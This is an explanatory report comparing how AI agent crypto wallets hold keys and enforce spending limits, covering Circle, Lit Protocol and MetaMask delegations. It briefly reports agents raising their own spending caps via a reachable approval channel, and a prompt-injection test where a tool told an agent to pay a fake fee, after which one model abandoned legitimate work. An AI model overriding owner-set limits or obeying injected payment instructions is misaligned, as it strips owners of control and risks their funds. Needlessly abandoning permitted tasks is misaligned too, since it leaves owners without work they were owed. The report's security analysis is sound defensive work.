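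To get them, the parties can use a form of encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. One party encrypts its secret and sends it to the other, which multiplies it by its own secret, adds a random number as a mask and sends the result back. The two then hold numbers that add up to the product, and neither has learned the other's secret. They also have to invert k, which nobody knows, so they choose a second secret, g, and reveal only the product kg. Anyone can invert that product, and multiplying the result by g gives k⁻¹.

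Each party also has to prove that it followed the rules, because a malformed message could expose information about the other's share. This takes more messages and code than Schnorr, but Lit Protocol's *Now Live* advertised ECDSA signatures in under a second from a network of separate operators.

### Flaws in threshold-signing software

The extra code has led to real losses. In July 2021 Anyswap, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, lost almost $8 million because its signing network had used the same random number in two signatures. The small example shows how this reveals the key. Reusing the random number 13 with e = 2 gives a second signature of 6. The two signatures differ by 3 and the two values of e differ by 4, so four times the key must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 17, which means the key is 5. The attacker needed only the two public signatures, not a share of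 the key. Anyswap corrected its software and later renamed itself Multichain.

In August 2023 Fireblocks, a custody-technology company, disclosed BitForge, a set of flaws in software for several common ECDSA protocols. Some programs skipped a check on the encryption key another party supplied, which could let one corrupt party extract the rest of the private key over a series of signatures. Others kept signing after a failed attempt, although the protocol required them to stop. Coinbase, Binance and the wallet company Zengo fixed their software. In late 2025 the maintainers of cggmp21, an open-source library for a newer protocol, fixed another missing check that had let a single malicious signer reconstruct the key.

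All these flaws have fixes, but a wallet that contains an old copy of a library is still vulnerable. *Key management* doesn't name the protocol that Circle's wallets use, so customers have to trust the company to keep the software up to date.

### Circle Agent Wallets: two shares on one company's servers

Circle's *UC-secure Distributed Key Generation for Hardware-Bound Shares* describes the common split-key wallet model, in which the user's devices hold at least one share and a provider holds another and must co-sign every transaction. A thief has to break into both the user's phone and the provider, and neither the user nor the provider can pay alone.

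Circle Agent Wallets split the key into two shares, and every signature requires both. But according to *Key management*, Circle hosts both of the nodes that hold the shares for the wallet type Agent Wallets are built on. The owner holds a login credential rather than a key share. Only some of Circle's developer wallets allow separate parties to hold the shares.

| Circle wallet | Who runs the two nodes | What authorises a signature |
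|---|---|---|
| Agent Wallet | Circle runs both | The owner's logged-in session |
| Developer wallet, default | Circle runs both | A secret on the developer's server |
| Developer wallet, shared | Circle and the developer run one each | A service on the developer's server |
| Developer wallet, self-hosted | The developer runs both | A service on the developer's server |

With both nodes at Circle, splitting the key still protects against an intruder who reaches only one node or a thief who takes one disk. It protects much less against someone who controls Circle's systems as a whole.

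Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) says the shares work only with the user's secret credential and that Circle "cannot unilaterally move funds without the user's involvement". The strength of this protection depends on what the credential does. If it decrypts something that Circle doesn't have, even Circle's engineers can't sign without it. If the software merely checks it, they could change the software. An earlier design suggests that the credential's role may be complicated. According to Circle's *Wallet Security*, the developer, the user and Circle each held a piece of an access key, which gave access to signing through three nodes. The user's piece protected access to the signing key but was not a share of it.

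Circle says this type of wallet needs an active user session for every signature and is not designed for automated transactions where no user is present. An agent wallet gets around this with a long session. Circle keeps a login valid for 28 days, so the user's only involvement in most payments is having logged in within that period.

### The USDC cap and its gaps

Circle's own service enforces the spending limits. According to Circle, it rejects any request that exceeds a limit or breaks an address rule. An owner has to set four caps together, and each must be at least as large as the one before. For the wallet with 1,000 USDC, the rules might look like this:

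| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Per transaction | 50 USDC |
| Per day | 50 USDC |
| Per week | 350 USDC |
| Per month | 1,550 USDC |
| Permitted recipients | The data supplier, the hosting company and the translator |

These few settings cover the whole policy, including the daily total that Coinbase's policy engine can't track. If an owner sets no cap, Circle applies a default limit of 100 USDC a month.

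The caps count only USDC and EURC, Circle's euro token, although the wallet can hold ether and many other tokens. Lobstar Wilde's transfer of LOBSTAR would not have counted towards the caps. The recipient list applies to only one blockchain, so an owner has to repeat it on every chain the agent uses.

Older approvals leave another gap. An approval lets another address, often an exchange contract, withdraw tokens from the wallet later, up to an amount called an allowance. When the agent requests an approval, Circle counts the full allowance against the cap. But its rules cover only requests that go through Circle, and they don't cancel older allowances. If the wallet once approved a contract to withdraw 1,000 USDC, that contract can still take the money directly on the blockchain. Owners should check for older allowances before giving an agent the wallet.

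Circle promises less in its terms than in its documentation. In the terms, it warns that the limits may fail because of software errors or race conditions, in which two requests arrive so close together that both pass a check only one should have passed. If Circle can't determine an amount in advance, it may not enforce the limit and may only send an email afterwards. It also caps its liability at $250, a quarter of the money in the wallet.

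### Who can change the cap

Anyone with a valid login can view the limits. Circle's *Skill*, a set of instructions for agents, requires a human to set or reset a limit by entering a code that Circle sends by email, separate from the login code. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, October 2026) reported that agents could lift their own spending cap when they could reach the channel for approving the change. Circle has since added a warning to its documentation to keep that channel away from the agent.

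Circle is the other party that could change the cap, because the rules are on its servers. Its terms allow it to add transaction caps, holds and other restrictions without notice. They don't mention a right to loosen an owner's limits, but nothing outside Circle would prevent it from doing so.

To change a limit or address list, the owner has to reset it and then enter the new version. Resetting an address list can also remove other rules on that chain, so it's safer to stop the agent until all the rules are back in place.

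### Lit Protocol: from seven operators to one enclave

Until 2026, Lit Protocol split its keys among separate operators. Developers supplied a small program, called a Lit Action, that set the conditions for a signature, such as a maximum amount. The operators' nodes ran the program and signed jointly if the conditions were met.

The last of these networks, Naga, generated its keys on 17 December 2025 with seven node operators, whom Lit had chosen through a month-long contest based on staked tokens. According to Lit Protocol's *Lit v1 Update and Next Phase*, the operators also had to pass an enclave attestation. A thief would therefore have had to extract shares from several enclaves run by different operators. Lit's launch announcement doesn't give the threshold, but the review site CoinClear says two thirds of the nodes typically had to take part, which would mean five of the seven.

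Naga lasted about fifteen weeks. On 26 February, Lit Protocol (2026) announced a replacement called Chipotle, and its *Naga Network Sunset & Lit v3 Transition* gave 1 April as Naga's last day. Lit Protocol said it replaced Naga because every signature required several machines to exchange messages, which made the service slower, more expensive and harder to expand. Developers also had to install special software to use Naga, whereas any agent that can send a web request can use Chipotle.

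Lit Protocol now runs each request inside a single enclave. *Lit V3 Is Live* explains that the enclave holds a root key and derives each wallet's signing key from it when needed. The hosted service therefore has no signing threshold, and adding nodes no longer means a thief must break into more machines. Someone who extracted the root key could presumably derive every customer's wallet keys. Lit's documentation names AMD's SEV-SNP hardware on one page and Intel's TDX on another, and researchers with physical access extracted secrets from both in 2025.

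Frequent network changes can also burden owners. When Lit retired Datil, the network before Naga, it told developers in *Sunsetting Lit V0 (Datil)* that existing keys would not carry over. Developers had to create new keys, so an owner with 1,000 USDC at an old address had to move it before Datil closed.

### A 20 USDC payment through Lit

Lit now stores its permissions in smart contracts on the Base blockchain. An owner creates a group, which lists certain wallets and the Lit Actions that may use them. The agent gets an API key that can run the actions in that group. To pay the translator:

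1. The agent sends its API key, the action's code and the details of the payment.
2. The enclave computes a hash of the code.
3. It reads the contracts on Base to check that the API key may use the group and that the group lists both this code and this wallet.
4. If so, it runs the code, which compares the payee and amount with the limits the owner wrote into it.
5. The code obtains the wallet's key inside the enclave, signs the payment and returns the signature.

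Lit Protocol says an agent cannot approve new code if its API key only has permission to run actions. The enclave reads the current rules every time, so a change by the owner takes effect as soon as it is on the chain. Reading them incurs no network fee.

The 50 USDC limit per payment and the list of three payees are easy to write into an action. A daily total is harder because it depends on what the agent has already spent. Lit Protocol's *Documentation* describes how an action can sign records that the developer's app then stores. Nobody can forge such a record, but someone who controls the database can reset the daily total by restoring yesterday's copy. Adding up past payments from the blockchain is safer, because the agent's machine can't alter them. The action would also need to stop two simultaneous requests from spending the same 50 USDC, which it could do by giving both transactions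 the same nonce, since the chain accepts only one of them.

The code that checks the payment also handles the private key. A badly written action could return the key to the agent along with the signature, so the owner needs someone to review the whole program, not just the limit in it.

Lit also offers Agent Keychain, which stores passwords and API keys and releases them only to agents the owner has approved. For some services, including Stripe and GitHub, the agent can use a credential without receiving it. Another tool, Lit Triggers, runs an action on a schedule or in response to an event. It could pay the hosting company's fixed monthly bill without a language model, so an attacker would have no model to mislead.

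### Who controls Lit's rules

An owner can choose between two modes. In API mode, Lit manages the credential that owns the account, and API keys with the right permissions can edit groups through Lit's service. In ChainSecured mode, the contract accepts changes only from a wallet the owner controls. An owner who has left an agent in charge of 1,000 USDC should switch to ChainSecured mode, although the switch is permanent.

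Lit Protocol claims that nothing outside the blockchain, "not even Lit", can make a key sign against the current rules. But according to the same page, any two of the four people who control Lit's shared account, called a Safe, can upgrade the contract that stores the rules and approve new software for the enclave. An upgrade takes effect immediately.

Lit has thus moved the threshold from signing with keys to approving software. Signing a payment may once have required five of seven operators. Now two of four people can approve a program that signs anything, though someone must also deploy it. Lit Protocol stresses that approval and deployment are separate, public steps, but public notice does little to help owners if the money can leave minutes later.

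Lit uses an enclave system made by the company Phala. Phala's own Safe, which requires two of three signatures, controls the list of approved operating systems and key-service software. Two dishonest signers might be able to get around Lit's approval by running Lit's genuine program on an operating system that spies on it.

A smaller concern is that a release stays approved until Lit's signers remove it, so someone with deployment access could bring back an old version with a known flaw. Owners who want more control can run Lit's software themselves, approve each release and add a waiting period. This is too much work for a wallet with 1,000 USDC, but a firm with many agents might find it worthwhile.

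### Multichain: many nodes in one cloud account

Multichain held customers' tokens in pools on one blockchain and issued matching tokens on another. Its nodes held shares of the keys to these pools, and the company presented this network as decentralised. In May 2023 Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. On 6 July more than $125 million left the pools, most of it from the bridge to the Fantom blockchain.

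Multichain's team said on 14 July that all the node servers ran in Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which the rest of the team could not access. According to the team, a relative later gained access and moved some of the remaining funds, saying this was to protect the money, and police then detained the relative too. The team shut the service down. Circle blocked addresses holding about $63 million of the USDC that had left the pools.

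The public record doesn't establish who made the transfers on 6 July. The description of the servers comes from the team, which had reason to blame someone who couldn't reply. But it fits what happened on the blockchain. If independent operators had run separate servers, each would have had to take part in the transfers, unless the signing software failed as it had in 2021.

A threshold sets how many key shares are needed to sign, but it doesn't guarantee that different people hold them. Suppose each of seven nodes has a one percent chance of being compromised in a given year, and a thief needs five. If the nodes fail independently, the thief's chance of success is about one in 500 million. If one cloud account with the same one percent risk controls all seven, the chance is one percent.

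Operators with separate cloud accounts may still not be independent. Seven firms that install every update from the same developer all depend on that developer. Lit's contest for Naga was based on staked tokens, and a wealthy participant can stake tokens under several names. To judge a network's independence, an owner needs to know who pays for the servers, who can log in to them and who releases the software.

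Collusion is also harder to trace than with a multisig, where each signature appears on the chain separately. A threshold signature doesn't show which holders took part. If five of seven operators colluded to sign away the 1,000 USDC, the ledger would show one valid payment, and the two honest operators could not use it to prove they had refused.

A higher threshold makes theft harder but leaves the network more exposed to outages. If five of seven operators must sign, any five can steal the money and any three can stop every payment. If a key has two shares and both are required, one missing share locks the money.

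### Circle and the five tests

If the owner has set the recipient list, a misled agent can't send USDC to a stranger, and it can overpay the three listed payees by at most 50 USDC a day. With the default settings, it could send a stranger 100 USDC a month.

An attacker who copies the agent's machine gets no key share. The login session on it may still be valid for up to 28 days, and the attacker can use it within the limits. An attacker who can also read the owner's email can log in again and change the limits.

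The split gives the owner little protection from a dishonest Circle or an intruder with broad access to its systems, because Circle runs both nodes, writes their software and enforces the cap. A developer wallet with shared hosting would protect the owner better against both, provided the owner's node runs on a machine that the agent can't reach.

The agent can't raise the limit or add a payee as long as it can't read the emailed code. Breckenridge and colleagues recommend approval on a trusted device outside the agent's control, such as a phone or a hardware wallet, because the owner then doesn't have to keep the agent out of an inbox. A Circle employee with enough access could presumably still change the rules.

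If Circle goes offline, the owner has no share to sign with and has to wait. Circle's terms also allow it to end the service at any time without notice. *Building MPC Wallets* describes a split-key design that avoids this dependence. The user and the provider each encrypt their share under a backup key that only the user can unlock, so the user can recover the whole private key even if the provider refuses to help. *Key management* mentions a backup tool only for developer wallets. For agent wallets, it describes recovering a forgotten PIN by answering security questions, which does not help while Circle's servers are down.

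### Lit and the five tests

With Lit, what a misled agent can do with the wallet depends on the owner's code. An action with a payee list blocks a payment to a stranger, but repeated payments to the translator could still empty the wallet if the code doesn't track the daily total.

An attacker who has a copy of the machine can run only the approved actions, as long as the agent's API key has no other permissions. In API mode, if the key can also edit the group, the attacker could add a program that sends away all 1,000 USDC.

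Owners have more evidence about Lit's conduct than about Circle's, because anyone can see which software Lit's signers have approved and compare it with the published code. But owners don't have more time to react, because if two signers were compromised, a deployment could defeat the rules before most owners noticed.

In ChainSecured mode, changing the limit takes a transaction from the owner's wallet. Neither the agent nor a thief with its API key can make that transaction, as long as the wallet's key is not on the agent's machine. Lit's signers can still replace the contract that enforces the rules.

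If Lit's service stops, the rules remain on the blockchain but nobody can sign with the key. The owner can prepare for this by approving an action that returns the wallet's key in encrypted form, running it once and storing the result offline. The owner must then remove that action from the group, or the agent could run it too.

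## Limits written into a contract: MetaMask's delegations

Lit Protocol stores its rules on the blockchain, but an enclave reads them and decides whether to sign, so the rules can't stop a thief who has extracted the key. A smart-contract account holds the 1,000 USDC itself and runs the owner's rules on the blockchain during each payment, so a payment that breaks a rule fails even if the agent's key has signed it.

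MetaMask offers such accounts through its Smart Accounts Kit, a set of developer tools. The owner signs a delegation, which gives the agent's own key limited permission to act for the account, and the chain enforces the limits. The kit is separate from MetaMask's Agent Wallet, the server product covered in The Block's *MetaMask debuts Agent Wallet giving AI bots self-custody access to Ethereum* (2026). According to MetaMask's *Trading modes*, the Agent Wallet keeps its allowlists and daily limit in a policy on the server wallet, and the owner can drop both by approving a switch to "Beast Mode".

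### Ordinary accounts, contract accounts and four standards

An ordinary Ethereum account has one private key, and the network accepts any transaction with a valid signature from that key, so the account can't enforce a spending limit. A smart-contract account is instead controlled by code that determines which signatures are valid and what each signer may do. For example, it can accept the owner's signature for any transaction but the agent's only for small payments.

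A contract account can't start a transaction and pay its fee, because Ethereum lets only ordinary accounts do this, as its *Proposal for account abstraction via alternative mempool* explains. ERC-4337, which Buterin, Weiss and colleagues (2021) set out in *EIP-4337*, works around this without changing Ethereum's consensus rules. The user signs a request called a user operation and sends it to a bundler, a service that collects and simulates these requests and submits them to the chain, according to MetaMask's *Bundler methods (ERC-4337)*. A shared contract called the EntryPoint has the account's code check the signature, runs the requested action and repays the bundler, as Alchemy's *What is account abstraction* describes. A third party can cover the fee, so the wallet doesn't have to hold ether. Algithami credits ERC-4337 with separating the authority to make a payment from ownership of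 a key.

EIP-7702 lets an ordinary account run a contract's code. The owner signs an authorization that points the account at code already on the chain, and the account keeps its address and its 1,000 USDC. Developers also call this pointer a delegation, but it doesn't by itself give the agent any permission. The original private key still gives full control of the account. If a developer upgrades the agent's old address this way and leaves the key on the agent's machine, a thief who takes the key can ignore every rule in the new code.

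The other two standards deal with permissions. *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) defines a common way for a contract account to let another account act for it, and AI agents are among its intended uses. It does not specify how an agent gets that permission. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a standard request that an app sends to the owner's wallet, which can show, adjust and grant the request and later revoke the permission. EIP-7702 is final, while ERC-7710 and ERC-7715 are still drafts.

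### One payment under a delegation

Suppose the translator has sent the 20 USDC invoice. The steps below follow MetaMask's *Delegation*.

1. The owner's wallet creates a delegation that names the agent's address and lists the rules. The owner signs it and sends it to the agent. Nothing has reached the chain yet, so this costs no fee.
2. The agent submits the signed delegation and the transfer it wants to make to a shared contract, the delegation manager.
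3. The manager checks the owner's signature. For an ordinary account this means an ECDSA check, and for a contract account the manager asks the account's own code.
4. The manager calls each rule contract named in the delegation. One adds the 20 USDC to what the agent has already spent that day and compares the total with 50. Another compares the payee's address with the permitted one.
5. The manager has the owner's account send the 20 USDC.
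6. It then calls the rule contracts again, so that they can check the result.

If any check fails, before or after the transfer, the whole transaction reverses. No USDC moves and the day's total returns to its previous value, but whoever submitted the transaction still pays the network fee. If the agent batches three payments into one transaction and the third breaks a rule, the first two don't happen either.

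The second round of checks matters more for trades than for invoices. A rule can require, for example, that the wallet's balance of a token has risen by at least a set amount when the transaction ends. This helps against the attacks that Ghosh tested, in which an exchange contract changed between an earlier check and the trade. But MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* (its name for the rule contracts) warns that the rules "do not guarantee a final state", so the owner has to consider what a combination of them still allows.

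A delegation without rules lets the agent do everything the account can do. MetaMask therefore doesn't let users sign raw delegations in its browser extension. Instead, an app or agent has to send an ERC-7715 request, which the extension displays in readable form with the amount, period and start time. The owner should also check for a payee restriction, because those three settings alone could let the agent send, for example, 50 USDC a day to anybody.

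### The owner's limits as rules

The wallet's limits need only a few of the rule types in MetaMask's *Caveats reference*. For payments to the translator, a 30-day delegation might look like this:

| What it limits | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Token and daily amount | `erc20PeriodTransfer` | The USDC contract, 50,000,000 units per 86,400 seconds, and a start time |
| Function | `allowedMethods` | Only `transfer` |
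| Recipient | `allowedCalldata` | The translator's address, at the position in the data field where a transfer names its payee |
| Expiry | `timestamp` | Invalid from 30 days after the start time |
| Cancellation | `nonce` | The account's current number, which the owner can raise to cancel the delegation |

The function rule backs up the recipient rule. If the agent could call the token's approval function, it could give the translator an allowance, and the translator could then send the money anywhere. The period rule already excludes approvals, but an owner who later replaces that rule might forget that it did.

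Developers can easily get the units wrong. MetaMask's example of a period rule writes a limit of one token as 1 followed by 18 zeros, because most tokens have 18 decimal places. USDC has six, so a developer who copied that number for USDC would set a daily limit of one trillion dollars.

The payee list is harder to write than the cap. The recipient rule accepts one fixed value, and none of the listed rules allows a choice of several recipients. A payment must satisfy every rule in the delegation, so adding rules for the other two payees would block all payments. Separate delegations for each payee would work, but each would keep its own running total, so three delegations of 50 USDC would allow 150 a day. The owner could instead divide the budget, with perhaps 20 USDC for the translator, 20 for the hosting company and 10 for the data supplier. This keeps the total within 50, but whatever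 one payee doesn't need can't go to another.

A chain of delegations avoids the waste. The owner first delegates 50 USDC a day to a second account that the owner also controls. That account then issues three delegations to the agent, one for each payee. MetaMask's system applies the first delegation's rules to everything further down the chain, so payments to all three payees come out of the same 50 USDC a day. The agent must not have access to the second account's key, because anyone with that key can send the daily amount to any payee.

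Developers can also write their own rule contract. MetaMask's *Create a custom caveat enforcer* shows a short one that blocks a delegation until a set time. A contract that checks the payee's address against a list of three would not be much longer. However, somebody has to check the new code, since a mistake could let every address through.

### What 50 USDC a day adds up to

The period rule limits the rate of spending but sets no overall total. At 50 USDC per day, it permits 1,500 USDC over 30 daily periods. The wallet holds only 1,000 USDC, so the agent can empty it in 20 periods, ten days before the delegation expires.

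*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) warns that a display such as "50 per day" can mislead someone who meant to approve a single purchase, since the permission covers 350 USDC over a week. The paper calculates the total by multiplying the daily amount by the number of daily periods in the delegation's lifetime, counting partial periods as full ones. If the delegation expires one hour into the 31st day, the agent can spend another full 50 USDC that day, for a total of 1,550.

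The daily limit also resets at a fixed time, which the owner sets. An agent can send 50 USDC ten seconds before the reset and another 50 ten seconds after it, so 100 USDC can leave within 20 seconds. Unspent amounts don't carry over, so even an agent that has been idle for a week can't send more than this. A thief who makes the first of 20 payments just before a reset, and each of the others just after one, can take the whole 1,000 USDC in a little over 18 days. Coinbase for Agents and MetaMask's server wallet use rolling windows, which prevent an agent from spending two days' limits back to back.

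An overall cap is the simplest addition. MetaMask has a rule that limits total transfers over the delegation's lifetime, so an owner who expects to spend 300 USDC this month can set a 300 USDC cap alongside the daily limit. MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions* shows a similar choice for ERC-7715 requests, with one permission that resets each period and another that covers 50 USDC in total. The owner can also shorten the delegation's lifetime to seven days, which puts at most 350 USDC at risk but requires a new signature every week. If the owner signs a new delegation before the old one expires, the agent can spend under both during the overlap.

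Another rule releases money continuously. At 578 millionths of a USDC per second, the agent can spend about 49.94 USDC more each day, and there is no reset that doubles the amount. But any unspent amount builds up, so after ten idle days the agent could send almost 500 USDC at once. This rule therefore suits steady bills better than occasional purchases.

### The owner's key and the agent's key

The rules restrict only the agent. The owner's key can cancel a delegation, sign a new one without limits or move all 1,000 USDC directly. It therefore needs the same protection as the key to any other wallet, and it should never be on the agent's machine.

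The agent needs a key too, because it must prove to the delegation manager that it is the account named in the delegation. In the set-up guide from Dynamic, a wallet provider, the user's wallet and the agent's wallet have separate signing keys. The agent's key can be kept in a file or an enclave, or split among several parties, and each option has the same strengths and weaknesses as it does without delegations.

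Crossmint's *The AI Agent Wallet Problem* (2025) proposes a contract account with two keys. The owner holds the owner key, for example in a phone's passkey or a wallet app, and can use it to stop the agent, withdraw funds or change permissions. The agent key is created inside a secure enclave, never leaves it, and can be used only within the limits set by the contract. Crossmint sells such wallets to platforms that host agents for many users. It argues that a key held only in an enclave would leave the owner without control unless the developer added a "backdoor", and that a key on the platform's server would let the platform take the money.

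In February 2025, Crossmint also said the agent's key can't leak. Researchers have since extracted keys from enclaves with WireTap and TEE.fail. The contract makes such a theft far less serious, because a thief with the key still can't pay an unapproved recipient or spend more than 50 USDC a day. For a wallet with three fixed payees, the enclave adds fairly little protection beyond the contract's, and a small business could reasonably do without it. The enclave adds more for an agent that trades, because the contract can't restrict it to a short list of recipients and a thief could profit from bad trades within the limits.

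An agent that pays its own network fees also needs some ether in its account. The delegation doesn't protect that ether, so the owner should keep the amount small.

### Code, upgrades and submission services

Owners who use delegations rely mainly on code. A flaw in the delegation manager, a rule contract or the account's own code could allow unauthorized payments from the accounts of everyone who uses that code, and nobody could reverse them.

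Consensys Diligence's *Metamask Delegation Framework* (2024), an August audit by the security arm of the company behind MetaMask, found a flaw in a rule that makes the agent pay a fee for using a delegation. Someone could apparently have paid the fee with another person's payment permission, so the auditors recommended checking that the permission came from the account using the delegation. The rule is unrelated to the USDC wallet, but the flaw was in the checks that run after a transfer, which are supposed to catch mistakes. A follow-up, Consensys Diligence's *MetaMask Delegation Framework* (2024), took five person-days in October and covered four new rule contracts, a different cryptography library and a change in the order of these later checks. Each addition gives owners more code to trust, so they should use as few rules as possible and prefer older ones that many people use.

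Anyone who can upgrade the account's code or the rule contracts can undo these limits, so the owner should find out who has that power and whether anyone can pause the delegation manager. Code that nobody can change is safer in this respect, but any flaw in it remains until the owner moves to a new version.

The chain has to run the code correctly and include the owner's transactions. On some newer networks, a single company decides the order of transactions, and it could delay a cancellation while a thief kept spending. Circle can also still freeze the wallet's USDC.

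Bundlers have less power. A bundler can ignore or delay a user operation, but it can't change the payee or amount, because the signature covers them. MetaMask's kit works with any ERC-4337 bundler, so the owner can switch to another. An agent with an ordinary account can also submit the transaction itself.

Isailovic and colleagues say users ultimately have to trust their wallet to implement permissions correctly. If the screen shows a limit of 50 USDC a day but the wallet signs a delegation for 5,000, the contracts will enforce the larger limit.

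### What a contract cannot judge

A payment can satisfy every rule in the contract and still waste money. The contract doesn't check whether the owner already paid the same invoice last week, or whether another hosting company charges half as much. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) distinguishes authorization to spend from authorization to judge.

In one of Ghosh's live trials, a tool that quoted exchange prices returned an instruction for the agent to pay a "fee" to a collector. Claude Opus 5.5 made the trade without paying, and Claude Haiku abandoned the whole task. The recipient rule would have blocked this fee because the collector wasn't an approved payee. But if the hosting company added the same fee to its own bill, the contract would pay it as long as the total stayed within 50 USDC. A contract also couldn't correct Haiku's caution, which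 left legitimate work undone.

Some questions can be turned into data that a contract can check. For example, the owner could have the contract hold the translator's payment until a reviewer signs to confirm delivery. The reviewer then judges whether the work was delivered, and the contract checks only the signature. This is worth the trouble for a large job, but hardly for a 20 USDC invoice.

### Replacing the signature scheme

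The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that the companies' unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. It names no algorithms, so wallet owners can't tell from it whether ECDSA is affected. They still have reason to prepare, because a large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA.

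If ECDSA became unsafe, the owner of an ordinary account would have to move the money to a different type of account, because the address comes from an ECDSA key and the network accepts no other kind of signature for it. The owner of a contract account could replace the code that checks their signature with a check for a post-quantum scheme and keep the same address and balance. Post-quantum signatures are much longer than ECDSA ones, so each approval would probably cost more in fees.

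The owner would have to make the change early, because a thief who can forge the owner's current signature could install a new check first and lock the owner out. The owner would also have to cancel old delegations and sign new ones. The agent's key and the bundler's account may still use ECDSA, but forging the agent's signature gives a thief only the agent's 50 USDC a day, and forging the bundler's gives access only to the bundler's own money. A weakness in the signatures that validators use would affect the whole chain, and no wallet could fix it.

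Accounts upgraded through EIP-7702 can't yet switch completely to another signature scheme because the original ECDSA key continues to work. *EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024), a draft proposal, would let the account's code disable that key permanently. Even then, the old key could approve withdrawals of tokens whose contracts check ECDSA signatures themselves, and Guo and Consigny say closing this gap needs a separate proposal. The current USDC contract avoids the gap by using an upgraded account's code to check signatures, but the owner would still have to make sure that this code rejects the old key. An account that was a contract from the start has no such key, so it is the better choice for an owner who wants to be able to change schemes.

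### The five tests

A misled agent can't pay a stranger if every delegation it holds limits payments to an approved payee. It can still overpay those payees by up to 50 USDC a day, or by 100 USDC in quick succession if it pays just before and just after the daily limit resets. If the owner sets only the daily limit, a stranger can receive the same amounts.

An attacker who copies the machine gets the agent's key, unless the key is in an enclave or split, with shares held elsewhere, and can spend within the agent's limits. The attacker can also pass the permission on to other accounts, but never with more authority than the agent had. The owner can cut off the attacker and those accounts by cancelling the original delegation, but this requires a transaction, and the attacker can keep spending until it takes effect.

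No provider holds a key to the money, so a dishonest MetaMask employee can't sign a transfer. But a malicious update to the wallet software could still misuse the owner's key or show a false limit, and anyone with upgrade rights over the contracts could weaken the rules. An owner who signs with a separate hardware device and uses contracts that can't be changed is better protected than they would be with any of the provider-run wallets.

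Only the owner's key can raise the limit or add a payee, so neither the agent nor a thief with the agent's key can do either. However, the agent can use ERC-7715 to request a larger permission any number of times, and a busy owner might approve a request without reading it.

If MetaMask goes offline, the money and the rules are still on the chain. The owner can sign with the same key in other compatible software and move the 1,000 USDC through another bundler. If the account was upgraded through EIP-7702, the owner can instead send an ordinary transaction, which requires some ether for the fee. But if the owner loses the key and hasn't set up a way to recover the account, no company can restore access. The agent could keep paying the three payees until the delegation expired, but nobody could move the rest of the money.

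## A test of what signed payment permissions allow

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, a paper by You et al. at the University of Notre Dame, opens with an example purchase. A buyer asks a shopping agent for a coffee subscription from a shop called Bean & Byte, for at most 25 USDC on Base, by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit that shows the shop's payout address, 25 USDC and Friday's deadline. Every field matches the request, but the signature also allows payments the buyer never approved. Whoever controls the shop's key can send the 25 USDC to any address, even next year.

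A permit, as defined in *ERC-2612* (Lundfall, 2020), is a signed message that sets an allowance rather than making a payment. Anyone may submit it to the token contract before its deadline. The deadline doesn't limit the allowance itself, which, once recorded, lasts until the spender uses it up or the owner changes it. The spender chooses where the tokens go.

If the shop collects its money promptly, the allowance is used up and the buyer loses nothing. But a thief who steals the shop's key months later can still use any allowance the shop never collected, for example because the order failed and the agent paid another way.

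A permit's fields alone are not enough to determine whether spending stops at the expiry date, because their meaning depends on the contract that reads them. Lundfall mentions that permits for the token Stake stopped spending at that date, while permits for DAI, which had the same interface, did not. ERC-8255, a published Ethereum proposal, would give ordinary allowances an expiry. The permit's deadline would still limit only when the permit can be submitted, and the spender could still send the tokens anywhere.

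### Mandates and authority closure

You et al. call the buyer's instructions a mandate, which specifies a chain, an asset, a list of payees, a cap on the total and a time window. They compare the mandate with the signed payment permission's authority closure, the set of all transfer sequences that someone holding the permission could cause. The holder may be the agent, the shop or a thief, and may choose when to submit the permission, try it repeatedly or split the amount.

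| | What the buyer approved | What the permit allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Base | Base |
| Asset | USDC | USDC |
| Recipient | Bean & Byte | Any address |
| Total | 25 USDC | 25 USDC |
| Time | Until Friday | No end date |

Safety requires that the mandate allow every sequence in the closure. In symbols, this is Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧, where σ is the signed object and M is the mandate. The definition uses sequences because payments that are each allowed on their own can together violate the mandate. For example, two payments of 15 USDC are each below a cap of 25 USDC, but together they exceed it.

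The paper proves from this definition that an object can meet the requirement only if it fixes the recipient, the total and the time of execution. If the holder can choose the recipient, they can choose one outside the mandate. If nothing bounds the total, they can repeat or enlarge the payment until it passes the cap. If the execution time is open, they can wait until the mandate has expired. If all three are fixed within the mandate, and the chain and asset are right, the holder cannot make a forbidden transfer.

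### Which signatures can meet the requirement

The paper sorts 13 families of signed objects by this rule. Several use Permit2, a shared contract from the exchange developer Uniswap. A user approves Permit2 once, usually for an unlimited amount, and the contract then moves tokens whenever it receives a suitable signature from the user.

| Signed object | What its holder can do | Can it respect a mandate? |
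|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transfer, sent at once | Pay the signed recipient | Yes, if the chain executes it promptly |
| Ordinary transfer, signed but held back | Pay the signed recipient at any later time | No |
| Approval or permit | Send tokens anywhere, with no end date | No |
| Permit2 allowance | Send tokens anywhere until it expires | No |
| Plain Permit2 transfer | Send tokens anywhere, once, before a deadline | No |
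| ERC-3009 authorization | Pay the signed recipient once, between two signed times | Yes |
| x402 payment through Permit2 | Pay the signed recipient once, before a deadline | Yes, if it names a genuine x402 contract |
| Delegation | Anything its rules leave open | Yes, with a fixed recipient, total and end date |
| EIP-7702 authorization | Install code on the account | Trusted code moves nothing by itself, but other code could take everything |

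For the "no" rows, no choice of amount or date helps, so the wallet has to refuse the whole type when the mandate names its payees and an end date. In a plain transfer through Uniswap's Permit2, for example, the spender supplies the recipient's address, and the permit that the owner signs doesn't include it. The one exception is an approval or permit that names Permit2 itself as the spender, which is acceptable because Permit2 needs a further signature before it moves anything. The signer then has to check those later signatures just as carefully.

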